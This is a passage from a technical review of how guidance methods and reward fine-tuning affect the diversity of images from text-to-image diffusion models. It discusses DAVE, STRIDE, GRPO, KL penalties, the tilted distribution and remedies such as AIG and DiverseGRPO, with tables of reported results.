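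Under heavy noise, the best prediction is close to the average picture for the prompt, which is the same for every seed. The proposed explanation is that this average could give all the images a similar layout before the differences in the noise have much effect.

Their method, DAVE, reduces the shared part. If μ is the average of the tokens h, it replaces each token by

α · μ + (h − μ)

with α below 1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 they used α = 0.5 in one block, during the first 15 per cent of the steps. On FLUX.1-dev and SANA1.5 they used α = 0.2 during the first 20 per cent. The method adds no randomness and needs no training.

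The timing of the effect supports the explanation. On Stable Diffusion 3, the change moved the finished images by an LPIPS distance of 0.72 when applied in the early steps, 0.11 in the middle and 0.10 near the end. Strengthening the average (α above 1) made little difference. The average itself may not be the cause, because Bhat and colleagues also made FLUX.1-dev more varied by adding plain Gaussian noise to its internal features.

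Kwon and colleagues tested DAVE on the 1,000 ImageNet labels and 500 COCO captions, generating ten images for each. They compared it with each model at its default guidance scale (7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 3.5 for FLUX.1-dev and 4.5 for SANA1.5) and at w = 2.

| Model and prompts | Vendi, default w | Vendi, w = 2 | Vendi, DAVE | CLIP, default w | CLIP, w = 2 | CLIP, DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
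| SD 3.5, ImageNet | 1.71 | 2.05 | 2.33 | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageNet | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 0.290 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| SANA1.5, ImageNet | 1.59 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| SD 3.5, COCO | 2.29 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.306 |
| FLUX.1-dev, COCO | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 0.304 | 0.301 | 0.303 |
| SANA1.5, COCO | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.08 | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.308 |

DAVE gave more diversity and better alignment than w = 2 in all six cases. This is good evidence that it shifts the trade-off between the two, because lowering w to 2 would have gained less diversity and lost more alignment. The diversity gains are modest, on a scale with a maximum of 10 for ten images, and DAVE had a worse FID than w = 2 in four of the six cases.

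In two tests, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, was higher at higher guidance scales, the opposite of the usual pattern. On COCO captions, lowering the scale of Stable Diffusion 3.5 reduced the score. On Stable Diffusion 3, the score rose from 2.54 to 4.19 as the scale w increased from 3 to 10, and DAVE lowered it slightly at w = 3. Damaged images at high scales might explain the rise. Until this is explained, the curve for constant guidance on these models is uncertain, and so is the size of DAVE's advantage over it.

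Kwon and colleagues also varied the length of the intervention on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using COCO captions and α = 0.5:

| Share of steps changed | Precision | Recall | Vendi | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.25 | 2.29 | 0.313 |
| First 10% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 0.307 |
| First 15% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 2.55 | 0.306 |
| First 20% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 2.61 | 0.303 |
| First 25% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 2.63 | 0.299 |

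Most of the gain in the Vendi score comes from the first tenth of the steps. Applying DAVE to the first 25 per cent of steps instead of the first 15 adds only 0.08 to the score and lowers precision by a further 0.10. A gentler setting, α = 0.7 over the first 15 per cent, raised recall to 0.41 and left precision at 0.78 and the CLIP score at 0.312. So DAVE has its own trade-off between diversity and precision, and its strongest settings lose a lot of precision for little extra diversity.

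DAVE adds negligible computation. On an Nvidia H100 processor, an image took 2,202 milliseconds with DAVE and 2,197 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs, and memory use did not change. The main weakness of the evidence is its measure of alignment, because a steady CLIP score does not show that DAVE preserves the number and positions of objects.

### STRIDE: noise in directions the network already uses

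STRIDE, the method of Yadav and colleagues, is meant for distilled generators, which developers train to make an image in one or a few steps. With one step there is no schedule to change. STRIDE instead adds a disturbance d to the tokens in the early blocks:

h ← h + α · d

To build d, the program finds the principal components of the current image's tokens, which are the directions in which the tokens vary most from place to place. It then generates noise that changes smoothly across the picture and keeps only the part that lies along those directions. Yadav and colleagues argue that the network removes noise in other directions as corruption.

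Their comparison supports this. They made ten images for each of 2,000 COCO captions with FLUX.1-schnell, a one-step model, and measured the average CLIP similarity between images from the same prompt. STRIDE lowered it from 0.738 to 0.683. The same kind of noise with no restriction on direction raised it to 0.762, so the images became more alike.

On SD3.5 Turbo, STRIDE lowered similarity from 0.771 to 0.725 with almost no change in the CLIP alignment score or in HPS, the human-preference score. On FLUX.1-schnell, it raised alignment from 26.7 to 27.7 but lowered HPS from 0.293 to 0.283. Yadav and colleagues claim that STRIDE dominates the other methods they tested on FLUX.1-schnell. This holds for diversity and CLIP alignment, but CADS had both lower similarity (0.659) and higher HPS (0.291) than STRIDE, so the ranking depends on which quality score is used.

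People noticed the added variety. Yadav and colleagues asked 119 participants which was more diverse, a set of four images from the ordinary output of FLUX or SD3.5 Turbo or a set of four made with STRIDE.

Participants chose STRIDE in 67.9 per cent of 1,370 answers and favoured it on 22 of 24 prompts. They were asked only about diversity, so the study does not show whether they liked the images. STRIDE also takes longer, with a reduced version adding about 29 per cent to the time per image on SD3.5 Turbo.

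### Gains that a higher guidance scale could explain

Many papers on guidance use preference scores to evaluate their results, and *Guidance Matters* found that these scores are biased towards strong guidance. For "An astronaut riding a horse", SDXL's HPS v2 score rose steadily from 31.5 at w = 5.5 to 32.6 at w = 20, although the image had begun to degrade. Average ImageReward and CLIP scores also rose over the same range.

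Colour is part of the reason, since strong guidance makes colours more saturated. The researchers took 20 real photographs and changed only their saturation. The HPS v2 score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and the count was the same for ImageReward. A method can therefore raise its scores just by having the same effect as a larger w.

To correct for this, *Guidance Matters* works out how much ordinary guidance each method contains. At every step, it splits the method's noise prediction into

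unprompted prediction + wₑ · (prompted − unprompted) + remainder

where the remainder is at right angles to the difference between the two predictions. The number wₑ, averaged over the steps, is the effective guidance scale. The researchers then run ordinary CFG at that scale and count how often the method's image gets the higher score. The table gives win rates on SDXL, averaged over five scores, for 3,200 prompts from a human-preference collection. A rate of 50 per cent means no advantage.

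| Method | Effective scale | Win rate against w = 5.5 | Win rate against the effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 61% | 53% |
| Self-attention guidance | 7.4 | 60% | 53% |
| Transcendent Diffusion Guidance | 8.3 | 56% | 48% |
| Perturbed-attention guidance | 6.0 | 53% | 51% |

Z-Sampling, which alternates denoising with steps that add noise back, clearly keeps an advantage after the correction. CFG++, which uses the unprompted prediction when it moves to the next noise level, keeps little. The researchers built Transcendent Diffusion Guidance as a decoy. It blanks out a random half of the prompt's tokens to create an extra reference, and its apparent gain disappears. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, they tested Z-Sampling, perturbed-attention guidance and the decoy on two smaller prompt sets, and none averaged above 50 per cent after the correction.

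The remaining gain is in preference scores. But on 30,000 COCO images, Z-Sampling had an FID of 17.3, compared with 14.2 for CFG at a matched scale and 13.6 at w = 5.5, so its images as a set were less like real photographs than CFG's.

*Guidance Matters* did not test interval guidance, autoguidance, CADS, DAVE or STRIDE. The bias may instead work against methods that add diversity, because those that weaken guidance can lose points just for producing duller colours. Adaptive projected guidance, which reduces oversaturation, won only about 40 per cent of comparisons both before and after the correction. A small fall in HPS, like STRIDE's on FLUX.1-schnell, is therefore hard to interpret.

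A diversity method should be compared with constant guidance at a lower scale. DAVE passed this test at one value, w = 2. *Initialization is Half the Battle* tested DivIn, a method that changes the initial noise, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found higher recall and Vendi scores than the base model at every scale from 3.5 to 7.5. But higher diversity at the same w doesn't establish a better trade-off between diversity and prompt adherence, since the new noise could also have made the images follow the prompt less closely.

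## Why does reward fine-tuning make images more alike?

Unlike guidance, which changes how a sampler uses a model, reward fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that its images score higher. The score comes from either a reward model such as PickScore or a program that checks the images against a rule. This training can greatly improve control. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts like those in GenEval and raised its GenEval score from 63 to 95 per cent. But when they trained the same model to raise its PickScore, without constraining it to stay near the base model, different seeds gave nearly identical images.

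This narrowing comes partly from the goal of maximising a score, partly from errors in the score, and partly from how the training algorithm collects its images.

### Gradients through the sampler

The most direct method calculates how each of the generator's weights affects the reward score, then adjusts the weights to raise it. Because the reward model is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score, then work backwards through the sampling steps to the weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) calls this Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, or DRaFT.

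A variant called DRaFT-K follows the gradient through only the last K steps. According to *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a handbook on these models, stopping after a single step made training substantially more efficient. Even this short version affects the entire image, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) used DRaFT-K to train SDXL on PickScore in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. For a prompt about an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, six seeds that had given varied poses and backgrounds lost that variety after training.

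According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT tends to reach high rewards faster than reinforcement learning. But it needs a reward with a usable gradient, which a program that counts boxes around dogs doesn't provide.

### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the model sees the prompt and the current noisy picture and "chooses" the next, slightly cleaner picture at random from a Gaussian. Only the finished image earns a reward. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses the identity

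gradient of average reward = average of [reward · Σ ∇ log p(next picture | current picture, prompt)]

where the sum runs over the steps that led to the image and the gradient is with respect to the weights. In practice, the program generates images, scores them, and makes the steps behind high-scoring images more probable.

This requires random steps, so during training Liu and colleagues replaced the deterministic sampler that flow models normally use with its stochastic equivalent. Each step then has the form

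next picture = mean + σ · √Δt · fresh noise

The network determines the mean, so the log-probability of a step is easy to compute. Apart from a constant, it is −|next picture − mean|² / (2σ²Δt). With too little noise, the reward rose slowly, and with too much, the images were so poor that training failed.

### One GRPO update

Flow-GRPO takes its name from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that came from language models. An update starts with one prompt, for which the current model generates a group of images. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 and only 10 sampling steps per image, against 40 for finished work, because rough images are good enough for comparison. The program scores each image and converts the scores into advantages:

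A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a group of four images has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The program then adjusts the weights to make the steps behind the last two images more probable and the steps behind the first two less probable. For each step it computes a ratio ρ, the probability of that step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. The quantity to maximise, averaged over images and steps, is

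min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A) − β · D(new model ‖ base model)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − c with 1 − c and any ratio above 1 + c with 1 + c. With c = 0.2, the best image contributes nothing more once ρ passes 1.2, and the worst contributes nothing more once ρ drops below 0.8. This limits how far one batch of images can move the model. The last term is the KL penalty. At each step, both models draw from Gaussians with the same spread, so the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ²Δt.

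After the update, the program discards the images and generates a new group. If it makes only one update per group, ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. GRPO then reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out.

Every denoising step that produces an image receives the same advantage. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) criticises this because the early steps settle the overall structure and the late ones refine the details. If an image scores well for its colours, the update also makes its layout more probable.

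Now suppose training has gone well, and a group of four images scores 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.0224, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The algorithm pushes the model away from the image that scores 0.80 as strongly as it did earlier from the one that scored 0.2. This doesn't help a user who would be happy with any of the four, and it makes the model less likely to produce the features that made the lower-scoring images different.

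The pressure to make images more alike stops only when their scores are exactly equal. A program that counts dogs can give every correct image the same score, but a learned reward model almost never will.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. For a given group, a penalty of β on the advantages is equivalent to a penalty of β times the standard deviation on the raw rewards. When the standard deviation falls tenfold, as it did between the two groups, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the raw rewards.

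### The tilted distribution

To see how much narrowing the objective itself demands, suppose that training could find the best possible distribution. Let q be the base model's distribution for one prompt, p the trained model's, and r the reward. The goal is to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β · D(p ‖ q)

The solution is the tilted distribution

p*(x) = q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/q(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

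β log Z − β · D(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so the tilted distribution p* is the unique optimum.

For example, suppose the base model draws four kinds of image for "two dogs in a park". All four satisfy the prompt, but the reward model scores them slightly differently. The effective number of kinds is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score.

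| | Reward | Base model | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers | 0 | 40% | 31% | 14% | 0.01% |
| Terriers | 0.1 | 30% | 32% | 29% | 1.0% |
| Greyhounds | 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 53% | 99% |
| Pencil drawings | 0 | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.002% |
| Average reward | | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of kinds | | 3.60 | 3.61 | 2.99 | 1.06 |

A mild tilt can slightly increase diversity, as it does at β = 0.3, because it shifts probability from the most common kind to rarer ones. At β = 0.1, the average reward has nearly doubled and the effective number of kinds is still about three. At β = 0.02, almost every image shows greyhounds.

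Two kinds of image with the same reward keep their relative shares, so retrievers remain four times as common as pencil drawings at every β. If their rewards differ, the ratio of the higher-reward kind to the other is multiplied by e raised to the reward difference divided by β. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e (about 2.7) at β = 0.1 and by e⁵ (about 148) at β = 0.02.

The tilted distribution gives some probability to everything the base model can draw. In a proof for a finite set of choices, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) calls this property a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is weak in practice, because at β = 0.02 a user would need to generate about 45,000 images to expect one pencil drawing.

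### Learning from preference pairs

The same formula makes it possible to train without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works directly from the preference pairs that developers otherwise use to train a reward model. The usual model of people's choices depends only on the difference between two rewards. When the reward is written as β log(p*(x)/q(x)) + β log Z, the difference no longer contains Z, and the probability that a person prefers A to B becomes

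σ(β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B))), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

Training adjusts p to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

For a diffusion model, p(A) is hard to compute because many denoising paths can lead to the same image. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO avoids the problem. It replaces the exact loss with an upper bound that needs only single denoising steps. The program adds noise to both images and lets the trained model and the base model predict that noise. Let e be the trained model's squared error minus the base model's. The loss for the pair is

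−log σ(−k · (e(preferred) − e(rejected)))

where k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the trained model becomes better than the base model at denoising the preferred image, or worse at denoising the rejected one.

If people's choices follow the formula DPO assumes, DPO has the same tilted distribution as its target and narrows the output in the same way. One-sided data can narrow the output further. If people chose the greyhound over the terrier in every recorded pair, the loss keeps falling as the terriers' share of the output shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of β.

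### What the collapse lemma proves

As β approaches zero, the KL penalty disappears and only the reward is left. Jena and colleagues prove that the best distribution then puts all its probability on a single image, the one with the highest reward. This is because the average reward can equal the highest reward only if every generated image has that reward.

The lemma holds for any training method and any kind of reward, as long as a single image has the highest reward. If several images tie, any mixture of them is equally good. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this in the proof and assume that the reward is not flat at its maximum. That assumption is reasonable for PickScore, but not for a rule that gives the maximum reward to every picture with exactly two dogs. Under that rule, a model could vary the breed and season freely and still earn the maximum.

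The lemma also describes only the optimum. It assumes that training can reach any distribution, but a real network has limited flexibility and developers stop training at some point. The lemma gives the direction in which training pushes the model, not how fast the model moves. A model whose training stops early may have gained most of the available reward and kept much of its variety.

Liu and colleagues found that early stopping was not a substitute for the KL penalty. With a suitable penalty, the model took longer to train but reached about the same reward as without one and kept its image quality.

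### Collapse caused by errors in the reward

Clark and colleagues wrote that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues reply that it is unavoidable whenever training maximises an average reward. They disagree partly over what the term means. Reward hacking usually means that a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer, but Jena and colleagues also use the term for the loss of variety.

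Models do exploit flaws in a reward. When Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty, the model reached 95 per cent on GenEval. But on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, its score for freedom from visible distortion fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and its ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, the GenEval score was the same, the score for freedom from distortion stayed near the base model's, at 4.01, and ImageReward rose to 1.03. The score on kinds of object not seen in training also rose, from 64 to 90 per cent, so the model trained with the penalty had not merely memorised the training prompts.

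Preference scores also have flaws. When Jena and colleagues trained models on PickScore or HPSv2 without a penalty, the images consistently had lower CLIP scores for matching their prompts than the base model's images. The trained models' images also looked more like cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photo.

A perfect reward would remove these faults, but if one image were even slightly better than all others, maximising the reward would still produce only that image. In that sense Jena and colleagues are right. They also consider a remedy Clark and colleagues tried, randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training. Averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image, so the lemma still applies.

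Yet reward errors can also cause a collapse that a correct reward would not. Suppose users like retrievers and greyhounds equally. A correct reward scores them equally, and the lemma allows any mixture. If a learned reward model scores greyhounds 0.01 higher, maximising that reward alone removes retrievers completely. With a KL penalty, the damage depends on β. The same error multiplies the ratio of greyhounds to retrievers by about 1.11 at β = 0.1 and by about 148 at β = 0.002.

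Such errors are likely. Jena and colleagues report that most reward models trained on large sets of human preferences agree with held-out human choices at most 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects differences in taste, and a single score applies the majority's preference to everyone, even when that preference is mild.

### Images that drop out of training

DDPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, meaning they learn only from images the current model generates. This can reduce variety even when the objective doesn't require it.

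A toy model shows how. Give each kind of image one adjustable number s, and let its share be proportional to exp(s). The gradient of the average reward with respect to that number is

share · (reward − average reward)

Suppose 60 per cent of the images are good pictures of retrievers, 10 per cent are good pictures of greyhounds, and 30 per cent are failures. Good pictures earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the average is 0.7. The gradient is 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.18 for retrievers and 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.03 for greyhounds. Both kinds earn the full reward, but training raises the number for retrievers six times as fast because they are sampled six times as often. The tilted distribution would keep the ratio of retrievers to greyhounds at six to one. Here the ratio grows, so the loss of diversity comes from the algorithm rather than the objective. A real network shares its weights between kinds of image, so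 the effect could be weaker or stronger.

Once a kind of image becomes rare, the algorithm gets little information about it. If greyhounds make up 10 per cent of the images, about 8 per cent of groups of 24 contain none. If their share falls to 0.5 per cent, about 89 per cent of groups contain none, so the reward can do little to bring them back.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* argues that the KL penalty has the same weakness in practice, because training estimates it from the current model's images. When the model stops drawing a kind of image, the signal that would restore it disappears. The penalty for losing a rare kind is also small. If the trained model drops a kind that had a 10 per cent share and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence from the base model is −log 0.9, about 0.11.

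DRaFT also generates its training images with the current model. Diffusion-DPO in its basic form uses a fixed collection of image pairs, so rare kinds of image do not drop out of its data, but it can only learn from the kinds in the collection.

### How much diversity is lost

Liu and colleagues' PickScore experiment is the clearest case of diversity collapsing without a fall in average quality scores. PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one. The distortion score improved slightly in both runs, to 4.16 and 4.22. Without the penalty, however, the images converged on a single style and barely changed with the seed. *DiverseGRPO* (2025), which proposes a remedy, reports that ordinary GRPO training produces images with similar faces, poses and font colours.

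Liu and colleagues conclude from example pictures that the KL penalty prevents the collapse, but they report no diversity score before or after training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports such scores for the same base model and the same type of reward. Its recall figures use the base model's images as the reference set, so the base model scores 1 by definition. It also rescales rewards to between 0 and 1.

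| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on PickScore | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.647 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.376 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 0.08 | 39.1 |

All three measures show a large loss of diversity. DreamSim diversity, which compares images from the same prompt, fell by 42 per cent without the penalty and by 38 per cent with it, so the penalty prevented only about a tenth of the loss. Recall is harder to interpret because it also falls when training gives every image a new style, even if the images still differ from one another. A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of images compared, and the base model's is above 40, so the Vendi scores cannot describe sets of 40 images from a single prompt.

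The results were similar on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. DreamSim diversity fell from 0.748 to 0.380 with GRPO, to 0.397 with DDPO and to 0.415 with GRPO plus a KL penalty. Here the penalty also lowered the reward from 0.59 to 0.55.

These numbers contradict the claim that a KL penalty prevents collapse, at least at the strength tested. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes a competing method, which reduced the incentive to find the best setting for the penalty. A stronger penalty (a larger β) would preserve more variety but lower the reward.

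The best strength also differs from model to model. Jena and colleagues added a KL penalty to DRaFT and tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 50. SDXL gave high-quality images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Each strength required a separate four-hour training run on eight H100 processors.

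## Can reward fine-tuning keep its diversity?

Fine-tuned generators can keep some of their diversity, but so far not most of it. To preserve it, researchers have penalized departures from the base model only in the early denoising steps, added a reward for unusual images, and mixed the tuned model with the base model when generating images. In a comparison on two base models and two rewards, the newest method avoided between a quarter and a half of the diversity loss that plain GRPO caused. However, that result uses the same diversity measure that the method was trained to increase, and the gain was smaller on another measure.

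### What a penalty on every step can't do

The KL penalty is meant to limit how far the distribution of finished images moves. In practice, developers add up the differences between the two models at each denoising step. Jena and colleagues maximise

reward − λ · Σ |tuned model's noise prediction − base model's noise prediction|²

where the sum runs over the sampling steps and λ sets the strength. A sum of per-step KL divergences is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images, so keeping it low also keeps the images close to the base model's. But it also penalises a model that makes the same range of images by a different path.

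Jena and colleagues describe three further limits. Developers must choose λ before training and retrain the model to try another value. The penalty also applies equally to all denoising steps, although the early steps determine which mode an image belongs to and the late ones mostly add detail. Finally, it pulls the model back towards all the base model's behaviour, including its faults. If the base model draws dogs in muddy colours, the penalty discourages cleaner colours just as it discourages the loss of the greyhounds.

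### When the penalty misses its target

A per-step penalty can also lead to a different distribution from the tilted one that developers have in mind. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed this in 2024 when they introduced Adjoint Matching, a fine-tuning method for diffusion and flow models. The difficulty is that fine-tuning changes the denoising steps but not the starting noise, which the sampler always draws from the same Gaussian. The penalised optimum therefore tilts the images separately for each start:

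p*(x | start) = q(x | start) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z(start)

This is the formula for the tilted distribution, except that each start has its own Z, so the average over all starts is generally not the tilted distribution.

Suppose half of the starts lead to retrievers 99 per cent of the time and to greyhounds otherwise, and the other half do the reverse. Greyhounds earn 0.1 more reward, and β is 0.1. The tilted distribution would contain e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, greyhounds. The penalised optimum raises the greyhounds' share from 1 to 2.7 per cent among the retriever starts and from 99 to 99.6 per cent among the greyhound starts, so only 51 per cent of all images show greyhounds.

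The remedy is to add so much fresh noise in the early steps that the finished image no longer depends on the start. Z is then the same for every start, and the average is exactly the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a noise schedule memoryless. For a flow model, the one they recommend has strength √(2(1 − t)/t), where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. A model fine-tuned with this schedule also gives the tilted distribution when developers later run it with a deterministic sampler.

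In the example, missing the target left the images more varied than intended, so this error can't by itself explain diversity collapse. But it can make the same β narrow the images by different amounts under different samplers. Correcting the error doesn't preserve diversity when β is small, because the tilted distribution is itself narrow.

### Turning the fine-tuning down afterwards

A developer can also train without any penalty and weaken the result later. Fine-tuning often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. LoRA scaling multiplies those additions by a number s between 0 and 1:

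new weights = base weights + s · additions

A user can try many values of s without retraining. Jena and colleagues prove that, if the training loss is bowl-shaped around the tuned weights, scaling gives the same weights as training with a penalty on distance from the base weights. The proof uses an approximation that holds close to the tuned weights, and s = 0.5 may be far from them. LoRA scaling also weakens the fine-tuning at every step.

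Their own method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), varies the mixture over time. It runs both models and combines their scores:

score = γ(t) · base score + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned score

The base model's weight γ starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The base model therefore steers some samples towards retrievers and others towards greyhounds, and the tuned model then refines each picture without changing the breed.

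At zero noise the formula contains only the tuned model's score, so the nominal target is that model's collapsed distribution. AIG can keep diversity because samples rarely cross between modes once the noise is low. A sampler that ran long enough at low noise to move between modes would lose that diversity.

Jena and colleagues compared AIG with LoRA scaling and the KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. They used DRaFT to train each model separately on PickScore and HPSv2, and generated more than 149,600 images for each of the four configurations. They measured rewards on over 1,600 general prompts and 3,200 prompts in four styles. To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the base model's images from the same seeds.

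One of their diversity measures, spectral distance, is new. Unlike recall and FID, it is meant to ignore a style change shared by all the images. It computes how far the image embeddings spread along each of their main directions, sorts these spreads by size, and compares the sorted lists for the two models. Shifting or rotating all the embeddings together leaves the lists unchanged.

On the models trained on PickScore, AIG had the best trade-off between reward and diversity for both generators, on every measure. LoRA scaling came close on FID but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. AIG's lead was smaller on the models trained on HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to do better than the KL penalty after PickScore training and worse after HPSv2 training. Jena and colleagues publish these trade-offs as curves, without a table of diversity values.

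This comparison may have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. To save computation, Jena and colleagues backpropagated through only the last sampling step, and they describe the same shortcut for the penalty. The penalty would then have acted directly on only the step that matters least for variety, though it could still have affected the other steps through the shared weights.

In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from AIG and from DRaFT without a penalty. They preferred AIG for diversity and quality, and its images matched the prompts about as well. Giving every participant equal weight did not change these results. But DRaFT without a penalty is the collapsed model, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer AIG to DRaFT with a well-chosen KL penalty or LoRA setting.

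AIG suits rewards that mainly change style. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes there is a high-reward image near each of the base model's modes. If the base model has laid out three dogs in the early steps, the tuned model takes over too late to remove one. In their experiments, AIG greatly improved image quality but did not significantly improve prompt consistency.

### Paying for rare kinds of image

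*DiverseGRPO* changes the training itself. The paper measures how alike images become as they share more of their denoising steps, and finds that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66 per cent of the change in diversity. Yet Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is weakest in those early steps, because it divides the difference between the two models by the variance of the fresh noise, which is largest at the start. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the penalty on a given difference between the two velocity predictions is proportional to t/(1 − t), so it is 81 times as strong when the picture is nine-tenths formed (t = 0.9) as when it is nine-tenths noise (t = 0.1).

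DiverseGRPO drops the division by the variance, which makes the penalty equally strong at every noise level. It applies the penalty only to the first four of the ten steps that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes during training. In the other six, the model can move away from the base model's colours and textures.

The method also adds a bonus to the reward. The program measures the DreamSim distance between every pair of images in a group and sorts the images into clusters. An image in a cluster of size n, in a group of N, earns

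quality score + b · √(N/n)

with b = 0.7. If 24 images fall into clusters of 16, 6 and 2, the bonuses are 0.86, 1.40 and 2.42.

A simple model of training shows why the bonus can stop a collapse. In this model, a cluster's share grows whenever its average reward is above the overall average. The cluster with the highest reward takes over completely if there is no bonus, but with the bonus, the shares settle where quality plus bonus is equal for all clusters. If greyhounds score 0.1 higher than terriers, the shares settle at about 55 per cent greyhounds and 45 per cent terriers.

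The base model's proportions don't affect that balance. Two clusters with equal quality scores would end up with equal shares even if the base model produced one nine times as often as the other. Any rare cluster also gets the bonus, including pictures with three dogs, so the quality score has to be strict enough to outweigh the bonus.

The researchers tested the method on two generators at nearly equal quality:

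| Base model and training reward | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, Flow-GRPO | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

Diversity, measured with DreamSim, rose by 14 to 19 per cent with no loss of quality. The early penalty helped on its own, and the bonus added to the gain. But DreamSim also defines the clusters that earn the bonus. FID against the base model's images improved by 9 to 23 per cent, though FID also responds to changes in style. The Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty, because the researchers found that it slowed the improvement in quality too much for a comparison. The results therefore show a gain over training without a KL penalty, but not over training with a well-tuned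 one.

### Changing what the penalty compares

GARDO, another method from 2025, applies the penalty selectively. According to the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, it mainly penalises images whose reward scores are uncertain, since these are the most likely to exploit the reward model's flaws. It also adds a diversity term to the reward and updates the reference model during training, so that the penalty no longer pulls the generator towards the original base model's faults.

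Updating the reference during training weakens the limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. Suppose training with an ordinary KL penalty reaches its optimum, q(x) · exp(r(x)/β), and the result becomes the new reference. The next optimum is proportional to q(x) · exp(2r(x)/β), which is what half the β would have given from the start. After five rounds at β = 0.1, the model would match the optimum for β = 0.02, which meant 99 per cent greyhounds in the earlier example of four kinds of dog picture. GARDO therefore depends more on its diversity term than it would with a fixed reference.

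The survey also covers Data-regularized Diffusion RL (DDRL), which reverses the divergence. It penalises D(data ‖ tuned model), where the data are a fixed set of images. This penalty becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to a kind of image in the set. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it still provides a training signal after the model stops generating greyhounds, because the greyhounds are still in the data.

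### DRIFT and the size of the recovery

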